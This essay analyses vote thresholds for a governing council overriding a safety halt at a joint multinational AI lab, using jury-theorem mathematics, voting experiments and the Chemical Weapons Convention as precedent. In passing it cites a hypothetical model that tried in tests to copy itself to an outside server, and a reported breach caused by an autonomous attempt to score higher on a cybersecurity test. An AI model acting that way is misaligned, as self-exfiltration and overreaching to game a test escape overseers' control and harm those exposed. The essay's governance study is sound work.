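# Vote thresholds for overriding a safety halt in a joint AI lab

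## The halt, the council and the two ways an override rule can fail

A joint AI lab is an organisation in which several states jointly fund, own and govern the development of advanced AI systems. Such a lab would probably have an internal safety authority with the power to order a safety halt, which stops a training run, deployment or other project that looks dangerous. The lab's founding treaty may let the member states, meeting in a governing council, override a halt by voting to lift it against the safety authority's judgment. The treaty then has to set a threshold, the number or share of votes an override needs. If the threshold is low, a bare majority of governments can restart a dangerous project for reasons unrelated to the danger. If it is very high, a single government can withhold its vote until the others give it something it wants.

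No joint lab is running yet. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research lab that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), private partners have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to add 100 million hours a year on the processors that train AI models. The consortium planned as its legal body still needs approval. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

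Two proposals go further. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation created in the 1960s to run communications satellites, as its model. Nine founding states would build AI able to do essentially all economically useful work. *Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a public institution, named after the European physics laboratory, that would develop trustworthy AI at a cost of €30–35 billion over its first three years.

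### Halts as companies order them now

At present AI companies mostly decide on halts alone. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced the latest one on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment (roughly, how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and the security around its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the trained model. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

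Anthropic ordered the halt, owns the project, and will judge whether the work has met the higher standard. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with the progress by January. Outsiders have little information to judge the halt by. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the pause on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false announcement this public would probably bring out a whistleblower.

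The delay may also postpone dangerous capabilities by less than its length suggests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tested it in a model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported a median postponement of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Research and development at the company continues while the training run waits. The group expects a larger effect from a measure in the same essay that sounds smaller, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. If Anthropic kept to that wait throughout the period of fastest progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

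These are medians from a model, and the forecasters attach wide uncertainty to results of this sort. They also measure only delay. Anthropic held off the run to do security and alignment work first, and that work could be worth having even if the halt did not delay dangerous capabilities at all. The estimate still matters for anyone designing an override, because what a council gives up by lifting a halt depends heavily on what the halt covers. Stopping one training run for six weeks is a much weaker intervention than stopping research for six weeks.

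Other halts in 2026 had other causes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own model training after a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face, caused by an autonomous attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026) reports that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' pauses were a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of today's ad hoc decisions.

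### Who would stop a project in a joint lab, and who could restart it

A joint lab could split the roles that Anthropic combines. Forethought's and CFG's proposals both contain parts of this arrangement, though neither was written around a halt and an override. Forethought's draft treaty requires more than a simple majority of the members for major decisions, including deploying a model and releasing its weights. It has no separate safety authority. It would put kill switches in the datacentres and give the leaders of every founding member access to them, but Forethought intends these as a guard against the United States seizing the project and says little about using them to stop a dangerous training run. CFG proposes two independent expert boards, one for the lab's mission and one for scaling and deployment. The boards would give guidance, and the member countries would keep ultimate control.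 If a board like that could order a halt and the member countries kept the final decision, the lab would have both a safety authority and a council that could override it.

It is not obvious that governments should have the last word on a technical judgment. The best reason to give it to them is that the safety authority will sometimes be wrong. Lifland thinks contested judgment calls about blocking models are nearly unavoidable, given the current state of risk assessment science. If no one can override a halt, a mistaken one can be corrected only by persuading the people who ordered it, replacing them, or amending the treaty.

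The member states also bear the losses from a halt. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, states that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A joint lab with serious rivals would face the same pressure, and Forethought lists falling behind competitors among the risks of a bureaucratic international project. Governments that have put billions into a lab would probably not sign a treaty that let its staff close it indefinitely with no appeal.

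One objection to an override is that those who decide on it may profit from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's first essay on slowing down, published in September, partly because Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was proposing to help set the pace of a race his company was winning. The same objection applies to a council, because its members own the lab and some of them will want what the halted project would produce. Moving the decision from a company to several governments spreads the conflict of interest among them but doesn't remove it. The case for an override therefore depends on having a suitable rule for it.

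### Wrong outcomes and bad reasons

A council that votes on a halt can make two kinds of mistake. One is a wrongful override, which lifts a halt that was warranted. Suppose the safety authority stops a training run because the model has tried, in tests, to copy itself to an outside server. Experts from the member states read the same logs and wrongly attribute the behaviour to a badly built test, and the council restarts the run.

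The opposite mistake, wrongful continuation, is keeping a halt that was not warranted. For example, a model for designing vaccines gets an alarming score on a test of weapons knowledge, and the council declines to lift the halt. Hospitals go without a useful tool for eight months before somebody finds that the test's answers had leaked into the training data, making the score meaningless.

Everyone in those two cases may have acted in good faith, but two further terms concern the reasons behind the votes. A frivolous override is one that members vote for on grounds unrelated to whether the project is dangerous. For example, the lab's anniversary summit is three weeks away and several governments have promised a launch, so members vote to lift the halt on the new model without opening the safety authority's report. Hostage-taking means withholding a needed vote to extract a concession on something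 else. For example, every member agrees that a halt on a weather-forecasting model was a mistake, but one government whose vote is needed refuses to support the override until the lab agrees to build its next datacentre in that government's country.

An override made for bad reasons can still turn out well. The governments concerned about the summit, for example, may lift a halt that was a mistake. How likely this is depends entirely on the safety authority's record. If nine out of ten of its halts are warranted, and the council's reasons for overriding are unrelated to the danger, then about nine out of ten overrides will be wrongful. A frivolous council therefore does more harm when more of the safety authority's halts are warranted.

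Hostage-taking either leaves an unwarranted halt in place, if the other governments refuse the demand, or puts a datacentre in the wrong country, if they give in. The result is worse when the halt was warranted and the government holding out has no view on the danger. Once it has its datacentre, it votes to lift the halt, and that vote is as frivolous as one cast for the sake of a summit. A concession can therefore secure a frivolous override even under a demanding threshold.

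A threshold counts votes regardless of the reasons behind them. A government that withholds its vote because it believes the model is dangerous has the same effect on the count as one that withholds its vote because it wants a datacentre in return, and the second government has a strong incentive to claim that its concern is safety. Among the votes for an override, one from a minister who studied the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion counts as much as one from a minister who has not read it. Raising the threshold makes all overrides harder, including justified ones.

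The voting rule can't distinguish honest error from bad motive, but the distinction is useful because better evidence reduces only honest error. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside every frontier AI company, with roughly the access that employees have, and similar evaluators might prevent some mistakes at a joint lab too. They would have no effect on a government that already knows the halt was a mistake and is holding out for concessions.

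### The model council

In this example, the model council has nine member states with one vote each. The safety authority has halted the project of one member, called the concerned state. (Forethought's project also has nine founding members, but it allocates votes by investment, and the United States alone would hold 52% of them.) The halt stands unless the council lifts it, and for now all nine states, including the concerned state, may vote.

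The voting base, the total from which a threshold is calculated, is therefore nine. A state that abstains or stays away still counts towards it, so abstention and absence have the same effect as a vote against the override. The blocking minority is the smallest group of members that can stop the override by not voting for it.

| Rule | Votes needed to override | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (more than half) | 5 | 5 |
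| Two thirds | 6 | 4 |
| Three quarters | 7 | 3 |
| Unanimity | 9 | 1 |

The last column can be calculated from the one before it. An override needs at least *k* votes from the *n* members. If *b* members withhold their votes, at most *n* − *b* votes remain, and the override fails when *n* − *b* is smaller than *k*. The smallest such *b* is *n* − *k* + 1, which is 10 − *k* for nine members, so the two numbers in each row add up to ten.

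In a small council, the exact wording of the rule can change how many votes an override needs. Three quarters of nine is 6.75, so a three-quarters rule requires seven votes, or nearly 78%. Two thirds of nine is exactly six, so a treaty that required "at least two thirds" would need six votes, but one that required "more than two thirds" would need seven. Under the second wording, the council's two qualified majorities (rules that require a fixed share above half) would need the same number of votes. None of the four rules requires eight votes, the threshold at which blocking an override would take two holdouts.

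If only frivolous members vote for an override, the council can withstand *k* − 1 of them, which is four under a simple majority, five under two thirds, six under three quarters and eight under unanimity. If the halt is a mistake and every member votes to lift it except those holding out for a concession, the council can still lift it with up to *n* − *k* holdouts, which is four, three, two and none under the same thresholds. The two tolerances always sum to eight, so each vote added to the threshold to guard against frivolous overrides reduces by one the number of holdouts the council can tolerate.

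That exchange is one for one in votes, but it may be much worse in practice, because members tend to share the motives for a frivolous override. In Forethought's plan every member receives profits in proportion to its investment, so an early deployment would pay all of them. If money motivates the council, the ninth vote for a frivolous override may be little harder to get than the fifth, and even unanimity would give little protection. Hostage-taking needs no shared motive, and under unanimity a single government that wants something can do it.

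## How the cost of each mistake sets the number of votes

How many votes an override should need depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Economists have studied which voting rule a member would want if it cared only about its own gains and losses. A much older statistical tradition deals with the rule most likely to get a factual question right. Whether a project is dangerous is mainly a factual question, so the statistical approach fits a vote on a halt better. The economic approach helps explain why states negotiating the treaty would disagree about the number.

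### Being outvoted and reaching agreement

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out the economic approach in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a book about how self-interested people would choose the voting rules they have to live under. External costs, one of two kinds of cost each person faces, are the losses they can expect from decisions others take against their interests. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock draw these costs as a curve that falls as more members have to agree. It reaches zero at unanimity, because nobody will consent to a loss they can veto.

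Decision-making costs are the time and effort spent on reaching agreement, and they rise with the threshold. *The Costs of Decision-Making* concedes that if these were the only costs, dictatorship would be the most efficient rule. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs. *The Rule of Unanimity* concludes that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching agreement took almost no time or effort.

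*On the Optimal Majority Rule* later modelled this trade-off for a large committee that considers random proposals until one gets enough votes. Requiring unanimity causes long delays, and a weak majority lets poor proposals through. The best threshold, as a share of the votes, equals the probability that a given member gets more than the average benefit from a proposal. If benefits fall evenly on both sides of the average, that is about half. But suppose overrides typically bring eight states a modest profit and expose the ninth, which hosts the datacentre, to the risk of a serious accident. The ninth state's expected loss lowers the average, so the other eight do better than average and the formula gives a threshold of eight ninths.

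Buchanan and Tullock's case for unanimity is weaker for overrides than for most decisions. Their curve measures losses from collective action, which here means lifting the halt. Under unanimity, a state can block a restart it fears, but it needs every other vote to end a mistaken halt. An accident could also harm people in countries outside the lab, who have no vote under any threshold. Consent protects only members who understand what they are agreeing to, so nine governments could unanimously agree to restart a model without realizing it is dangerous to all of them.

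### Deriving the threshold

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet studied the chance that a group gets a question right. His best-known result, now called the Condorcet jury theorem, is that if each voter is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* gives the theorem's assumptions: all voters are equally likely to be right, they decide independently, the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and a simple majority decides. Under these assumptions, nine members who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time.

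The theorem treats both mistakes as equally bad, which is rarely true of a halt. To allow for one being worse, suppose each of the council's *n* members is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and *k* of them vote to lift the halt while the rest vote to keep it.

If the halt is unwarranted, the *k* members are right and the others are wrong. The probability of exactly this pattern of votes is p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). If the halt is warranted, the *k* members are the ones who are wrong, and the probability is (1 − p)^k × p^(n − k). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable these votes are if the halt is a mistake:

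(p / (1 − p))^(2k − n)

By Bayes' theorem, multiplying this ratio by the odds before the vote that the halt is unwarranted gives the odds after the vote. Lifting the halt is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, that is, when the probability that the halt is warranted, times the cost of a wrongful override, is less than the probability that it is unwarranted, times the cost of a wrongful continuation. Rearranged, the condition is:

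(p / (1 − p))^(2k − n) × prior odds that the halt is unwarranted > cost of a wrongful override / cost of a wrongful continuation

The threshold is the smallest *k* that satisfies this condition. In *Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984), Nitzan and Paroush derived the best qualified majority from the members' ability, their number and any initial bias towards the status quo. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997) gives the general result for a committee of fixed size.

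For the model council, with *p* = 0.7 and even prior odds, five votes are enough if the two mistakes are equally bad. If a wrongful override is 10 times as bad as a wrongful continuation, the council needs six votes. At 100 times it needs eight, and at 1,000 times all nine.

| Votes needed | Cost ratios that justify this threshold | Chance of lifting a warranted halt | Chance of lifting a mistaken halt |
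|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 to 2.3 | 9.9% | 90% |
| 6 | 2.3 to 12.7 | 2.5% | 73% |
| 7 | 12.7 to 69 | 0.4% | 46% |
| 8 | 69 to 377 | 0.04% | 20% |
| 9 | 377 to 2,050 | 0.002% | 4% |

Under unanimity the council almost never lifts a warranted halt, but it also leaves 96% of mistaken halts in place. Suppose that lifting a warranted halt costs ten times as much as leaving a mistaken one in place, and that half of all halts are mistaken. The expected loss per halt, in units of one mistaken halt left in place, is then 0.54 under a simple majority, 0.26 with six votes, 0.29 with seven, 0.40 with eight, 0.48 with all nine, and 0.50 with no override at all. Under these assumptions, a simple majority is worse than no override and unanimity is barely better, while six votes gives the lowest loss and seven is nearly as good.

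Nobody can measure the cost ratio precisely, but the threshold is not very sensitive to it. When one member switches from keeping the halt to lifting it, the likelihood ratio rises by a factor of (7/3)², or about 5.4, so misjudging the cost ratio by a factor of five shifts the threshold by about one vote. The cost ratio varies by much more than that between projects. Restarting a weather model by mistake is unlikely to be a hundred times worse than leaving it halted by mistake, but the ratio might be far more than a hundred for a training run whose model has tried to copy itself to an outside server. This supports setting different thresholds for different kinds of halt, if the treaty can define the kinds in advance.

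### How good the safety authority and the members are

Assuming that half of all halts are mistaken favors the council. If nine out of ten of the safety authority's halts are warranted, the prior odds that a halt is a mistake are one to nine, and the votes have to supply nine times as much evidence as they would at even odds. Cost ratios of 1, 10 and 100 then require six, eight and nine votes. At a ratio of 1,000, no number of votes is enough, and the best rule is not to allow overrides. The more reliable the safety authority, the higher the threshold should be. However, the halts that reach a vote may be more doubtful than average, since members have little reason to challenge the obviously correct ones. The authority's overall record therefore probably understates the odds of a mistake in a contested case.

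The members' accuracy matters as much as the cost ratio. If they are right 80% of the time, seven votes are enough even at a cost ratio of 1,000. If they are right only 60% of the time, a ratio of 10 requires eight votes, and at 100 even a unanimous vote is not enough. Less accurate members need a higher threshold because each of their votes is weaker evidence.

Members will also differ in how well they judge whether a halt is warranted. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) shows that the best rule then weights each member's vote according to how informative its opinion is. If each member recognises warranted and unwarranted halts equally well, its weight is proportional to the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is its probability of being right. A state that is right 90% of the time would get more than five times the weight of one that is right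 60% of the time. It would be hard to get governments to accept an official ranking of their competence, so a treaty will more likely count their votes equally or weight them by something else.

A member may also be better at recognising one kind of halt than the other. Governments that want the halted project's benefits might spot 90% of mistaken halts but only 60% of warranted ones, because they lean towards lifting any halt. A vote to lift is then weaker evidence than a vote to keep the halt. With these figures and even prior odds, the council would need seven votes to lift at a cost ratio of 1, instead of five, and eight at a ratio of 10.

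Some votes may carry no evidence. Suppose three of the nine governments will vote to lift any halt, whatever the safety authority's report contains. Only the other six votes are then informative, and at a cost ratio of 10 the threshold rises from six votes to eight. In general, each government that always votes to lift raises the required number by half a vote before rounding up, and each government that always withholds its vote lowers it by the same amount. If the treaty's drafters expect equal numbers of both, the adjustments cancel.

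### Margins and proportions

In the formula, the exponent 2*k* − *n* is the margin, which is the number of votes to lift the halt minus the number to keep it. If the members' accuracy and the prior odds are fixed, the result depends only on this margin, whereas treaties usually express a threshold as a proportion, such as two thirds. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List 2004) compares a jury that votes 12–0 to convict with one that votes 507–493. If all the jurors are independent and equally competent, the second verdict is more likely to be correct, because its margin is 14 and the first jury's is 12.

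In practice, hardly anyone would trust the 507–493 verdict more, which is a good reason to doubt that a thousand real jurors are independent. The difference between a margin and a proportion still matters for a lab that expects to admit new members. Under a two-thirds rule, six of nine votes give a margin of three. If the lab grew to 27 members, 18 votes would give a margin of nine, which is as much evidence as a unanimous vote of the original council. Keeping the original margin of three would require only 15 of the 27 votes. List therefore suggests defining special majorities by their margin when their purpose is to find the truth, though this fails if members are better at recognising one kind of case than the other.

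The model council also treats six votes to none with three members absent the same as six votes to three. If the absent members have formed no view, the evidence is much stronger in the first case, with a likelihood ratio of about 161 compared with about 13 in the second.

### Nine members reading one report

The independence assumption is probably the weakest part of the calculation. The nine governments would all read the same safety authority report and test results, and perhaps consult the same few outside experts. A misleading report can therefore lead all of them to the same mistake.

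Even a small chance that shared evidence misleads every member makes a unanimous vote much weaker evidence that a halt is unwarranted. Suppose that in one case in a hundred the shared evidence leads all nine members to the wrong conclusion, and that otherwise they judge independently as before. The chance of a unanimous vote to lift a warranted halt then rises from 0.002% to about 1%, and the likelihood ratio for a 9–0 vote falls from about 2,050 to 4. An 8–1 vote still has a ratio of 377, because the dissenting vote shows that the shared evidence did not mislead everyone.

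If the evidence misleads all the members in one case in twenty, a 9–0 vote becomes slight evidence that the halt was warranted. This result assumes, artificially, that the evidence misleads either all the members or none of them. But unanimity can be suspicious for similar reasons when judges have been bought or pressured. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. An honest court is hardest to tell from a captured one when the vote is unanimous, so some dissent makes a conviction more credible.

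A council could hardly copy the Sanhedrin's rule, because nine governments that all wanted an override would arrange for one of them to vote against it. It would be more useful to make the governments less likely to share the same mistake, for example by having several national institutes run their own tests on the halted model from its raw logs. If nine states rely on three independent evaluations, they have something closer to three opinions than nine. Without separate evaluations, adding members or raising the threshold does little to protect the council from an error that all its members share.

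### Strategic voting under unanimity

The formula also assumes that members vote sincerely, each following its own evidence. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that under a unanimity rule, voters may have a good reason not to, even when they all want the correct outcome. They modeled a jury that needs every vote to convict, where each juror has a private impression of the evidence and nobody talks beforehand. For a council that needs every vote to lift a halt, lifting it corresponds to convicting, and lifting it wrongly corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant.

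A minister whose own experts think the halt is warranted can change the outcome only if the other eight governments all vote to lift. If those eight are voting sincerely, then eight independent groups of experts think the halt is a mistake and one thinks it is warranted. With even prior odds and *p* = 0.7, the odds are 377 to 1 that the minister's experts are wrong. The minister should therefore vote to lift, against their advice, unless a wrongful override is more than 377 times as costly as a wrongful continuation.

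If every minister reasons like this, a vote to lift is no longer strong evidence that the halt is a mistake, and it is no longer wise to follow the others. Feddersen and Pesendorfer look for an equilibrium, a situation in which no minister would do better by changing their own strategy. Ministers whose experts think the halt is a mistake always vote to lift it. Ministers whose experts disagree vote to lift it some of the time, at a rate where they would gain nothing by doing so more or less often.

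For the model council with equal costs, these members vote against their own evidence about 77% of the time. Under unanimity, the council then lifts 20% of warranted halts and 52% of mistaken ones. A simple majority voting sincerely would lift 9.9% and 90%, so unanimity, the rule that looks safest, does worse on both counts. Adding members can increase the rate of wrongful overrides, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found. Under the same assumptions, it is 14% with three members, 20% with nine and 22% with 27.

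The effect is smaller when wrongful overrides are more costly, because members become more reluctant to vote against their evidence. At a cost ratio of 10, they do so about 35% of the time, and the unanimous council lifts 0.4% of warranted halts and 14% of mistaken ones. A six-vote threshold still does worse on warranted halts, lifting 2.5% of them. But a seven-vote threshold with sincere voting lifts the same 0.4% of warranted halts as the unanimous council and 46% of mistaken ones, more than three times as many.

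*Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) proves that, under a qualified majority, sincere voting, in which members vote as their own evidence suggests, is rational only if the threshold is the best available one. At a cost ratio of 10, the best threshold is six votes. A member's vote is then decisive only when five others have voted to lift the halt and three to keep it. In that case, if the member's own evidence favours lifting, the odds that the halt is a mistake are 12.7 to 1, above the 10 to 1 needed to justify an override. If its evidence favours keeping the halt, the odds are only 2.3 to 1, so either way it should vote as its evidence suggests. Drafters who add a few votes to the threshold for safety give members a reason to vote for overrides more readily, which undoes part of the added safety.

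In their later paper, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich found that the best threshold is the same whether members vote sincerely, strategically or in a mixture of the two. So a drafter doesn't need to predict how strategically the governments will vote. This holds only if the governments share the same goals and each holds one of two opinions. When members can be more or less certain of their opinions, strategic voting may change which threshold is best.

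Governments differ from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors in at least two ways. They answer for their votes at home, and a minister who voted to restart a model against the advice of national experts would be in serious trouble after an accident, even if the reasoning about decisive votes had been sound. They also talk to one another. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) defends unanimity by adding communication and mistrials to the jury model. Communication clearly applies to a council, but mistrials apply less well, because a hung jury usually leaves the case open for a new trial, whereas a failed override leaves the halt in force unless the treaty sends the case to a fresh review.

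### What people did in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the strategic argument with groups of three and six people. Each group guessed which of two jars it had been given. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, and the other held seven blue and three red. Every participant privately saw one ball, which pointed to the correct jar 70% of the time, and then voted. The experimenters compared majority rule with unanimity, and in some rounds let the groups take a straw poll first.

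Under unanimity without a straw poll, the theory predicts that people vote against their own ball 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. Participants did so between a third and half of the time, and more often in the larger groups. They were clearly not just voting sincerely, though in groups of six they voted against their own ball less often than the theory predicted.

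As groups, however, juries that needed a unanimous vote convicted fewer innocent defendants than juries under majority rule did, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain both findings with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make errors. Under unanimity, one mistaken "no" vote is enough to prevent a conviction, and it would also be enough to prevent an override. Such errors would make unanimity safer against wrongful overrides than Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory suggests, but even worse at correcting mistaken halts.

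People in that experiment knew exactly how reliable their information was, which a government judging a frontier model would not. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, ran a version without stated probabilities and found that people could still vote strategically. So for the problem to arise, ministers only need to notice that their vote matters when everyone else has said yes, without calculating odds of 377 to 1.

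Discussion changes the results more than the voting rule does. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, had groups of nine decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity, with and without a chance to exchange messages first. Some groups had common interests and others had conflicting ones. Without discussion, the three rules led to significantly different outcomes, in the direction the theory predicts. With discussion, the differences shrank considerably and decisions improved under every rule. Participants generally used the messages to tell the whole group what they had privately seen.

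If governments also pooled their evidence, the council could decide using the evidence from all nine expert teams, and the number of votes required would matter much less. Members would tend to vote together after discussing the evidence, so a 9–0 vote could follow even if the original evidence was split 6–3. Members would then have to apply the cost ratio when judging the pooled evidence, because the final count would no longer show how strong that evidence was.

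Governments may not be so open. The participants in the experiment disagreed about small sums of money, and none had a national laboratory's results to protect. Requiring unanimity may not make governments talk either. Feddersen, who was studying how voting rules affect people's incentives to talk, told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity apparently "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". A treaty could instead require each government to share its experts' assessment with the others before the council votes.

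## Whether votes are needed to lift the halt or to keep it

The thresholds discussed so far assume that a halt stands until the council votes to lift it. A treaty could instead let every halt lapse after a set period, say 30 days, unless the council votes to keep it. A failed vote would then let the halt lapse instead of leaving it in place, so a high threshold would make the halt harder to keep rather than harder to lift.

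In the model council, a two-thirds rule requires six of the nine votes. By withholding their votes, any four members can preserve a halt that stands until six vote to lift it, or end a halt that lapses unless six vote to keep it. In the second case, the concerned state needs only three allies, and none of them has to argue for restarting the project or even attend the meeting.

| Rule | Members who can end a halt that stands until lifted | Members who can end a halt that lapses unless kept |
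|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 | 5 |
| Two thirds | 6 | 4 |
| Three quarters | 7 | 3 |
| Unanimity | 9 | 1 |

The last column gives the blocking minority under each rule. If keeping the halt requires unanimity, one member can block it, so the state whose project was halted could end the halt alone.

Under a simple majority rule, lifting a halt takes as many votes as keeping it, but the default still matters when members abstain or are absent. Suppose four of nine members vote to lift the halt, three vote to keep it and two are absent. Neither side has the required five votes, so the halt continues if it stands until lifted and ends if it lapses unless renewed. The same happens if the chair postpones the meeting.

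The jury calculation shows how much harm the default can do. If each member is right 70% of the time and votes sincerely, a two-thirds vote to lift ends 2.5% of warranted halts and 73% of mistaken ones. With a two-thirds vote to keep, 27% of warranted halts and 97% of mistaken ones lapse. Suppose again that half of all halts are mistaken, and that ending a warranted halt is a loss of 10 while leaving a mistaken one in place is a loss of 1. The expected loss per halt is then 0.26 with a vote to lift and 1.36 with a vote to keep, compared with 0.50 in a lab with no override. If the other assumptions hold, a two-thirds vote to keep is the best rule only when leaving a mistaken halt in place is between about 2 and 13 times as bad as ending a warranted one.

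The default also determines which governments a holdout can pressure. Governments that want to restart the project have to find the votes if a halt stands until lifted, while those that want to keep the halt have to find them if it lapses by default. Suppose a halt will lapse without six votes, and exactly six members think the training run is dangerous. Each of them can demand a datacentre in return for its vote, since refusing would restart the run, and the demand gets stronger as the deadline approaches.

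### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains the closest precedent for a safety measure that goes ahead unless governments vote it down. Any member state that suspects another of breaking the convention can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site in that state by inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

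Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request for it. Stopping it takes a three-quarters majority of all the Council's members, and they may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in the decision.

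The Council has 41 members and normally decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, according to the OPCW. Stopping an inspection takes three quarters, or 31 votes, assuming that an excluded state with a seat still counts towards the total. An inspection therefore goes ahead if at least 11 members don't vote to stop it.

The international lawyer Masahiko Asada analyses this "red light" formula in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). Members who abstain or are absent for unrelated reasons in effect support the inspection. Asada also expects the formula to shape the debate, because members who want to stop an inspection would have to argue persuasively that the request was frivolous or abusive. He concludes that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically.

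*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) describes a workshop in which 28 experts from eight countries worked through a fictional case. The United States delivers a request for an inspection at 7:45 in the morning. The Council meets at one in the afternoon, which leaves it less than seven hours to find the 31 votes needed to block the inspection, and it fails. The organisers wrote that outcome into the scenario, so it is evidence of what specialists thought plausible rather than of how governments would vote.

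Article IX also keeps the Council's deliberations from delaying the inspection. The main check on abuse comes later, when the Council reviews the inspectors' report. If it finds that a state abused its right to request an inspection, it considers whether that state should pay some of the cost. A joint lab could likewise let a halt take effect at once and review the safety authority's conduct afterwards.

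The three permitted grounds would be harder to copy. A council limited to them could not lift a halt just because it disagreed with the safety authority about the danger. Formally, this rules out overriding a halt for the sake of a summit, although governments could call the halt abusive and vote to lift it. It also leaves in place halts that result from honest mistakes. The halt on the vaccine-design model, which rested on a test whose answers had leaked, was wrong but neither frivolous nor abusive.

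Challenge inspections are also much less disruptive than most halts. According to Tucker, they last at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to an extension, and that state may cover sensitive equipment and remove confidential papers. An unjustified inspection is a limited nuisance, whereas a mistaken halt on a training run becomes more expensive every week. The convention's rule is therefore a better model for the first days of a halt, while the safety authority finds out what happened, than for a halt that has lasted months.

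### What an unused rule can prove

The Council has never had to vote on a challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no state had requested one since the convention entered into force. In another chapter of Thakur and Haru's book, Robert Mathews recalls that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests a year.

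Governments have suspected violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention without requesting a challenge inspection. At the convention's 2003 review conference, the United States accused Iran of holding chemical weapons but did not request an inspection. In April 2018, a week after a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, France and Britain launched airstrikes against three Syrian sites. Greengarden argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

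The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records a more recent use of a milder procedure. On 5 March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom jointly asked Russia for clarification. Russia had ten days to respond and replied on 13 March.

The threat of inspection might deter violations, but given the open accusations, deterrence is unlikely to fully explain the lack of requests. Asada suggests several other reasons: an inspection that found nothing might convince the public that a guilty state was innocent, a request might reveal intelligence sources, and the accused state might retaliate with its own request.

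The voting rule may add to the fear of retaliation. Because it takes 31 votes to stop an inspection, the United States could expect a retaliatory inspection to go ahead. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse inspections on national security grounds, but doing so would breach the convention. A rule that makes a measure hard to stop can therefore make governments less willing to start it.

A safety authority has no projects that a member could halt in retaliation. But its staff may depend on the council for budgets and reappointment, so they might avoid a halt that would embarrass a large member. The lab would then have no overrides on record, and its voting rule would look more successful than it was.

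The convention has 193 member states, which shows that governments will accept such a rule, but its record can't show whether 31 votes is the right number. Tucker reports that some officials and analysts worried the provisions would lose their credibility if nobody used them. Britain wanted challenge inspections to become more routine, while India objected that entering another's house should not be a routine activity.

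A joint lab could avoid this problem by making short halts ordinary. If the safety authority paused several projects a year for a few days each, a halt would seem less like an accusation, and the council would have a record to judge the authority by.

### Inspections that need approval

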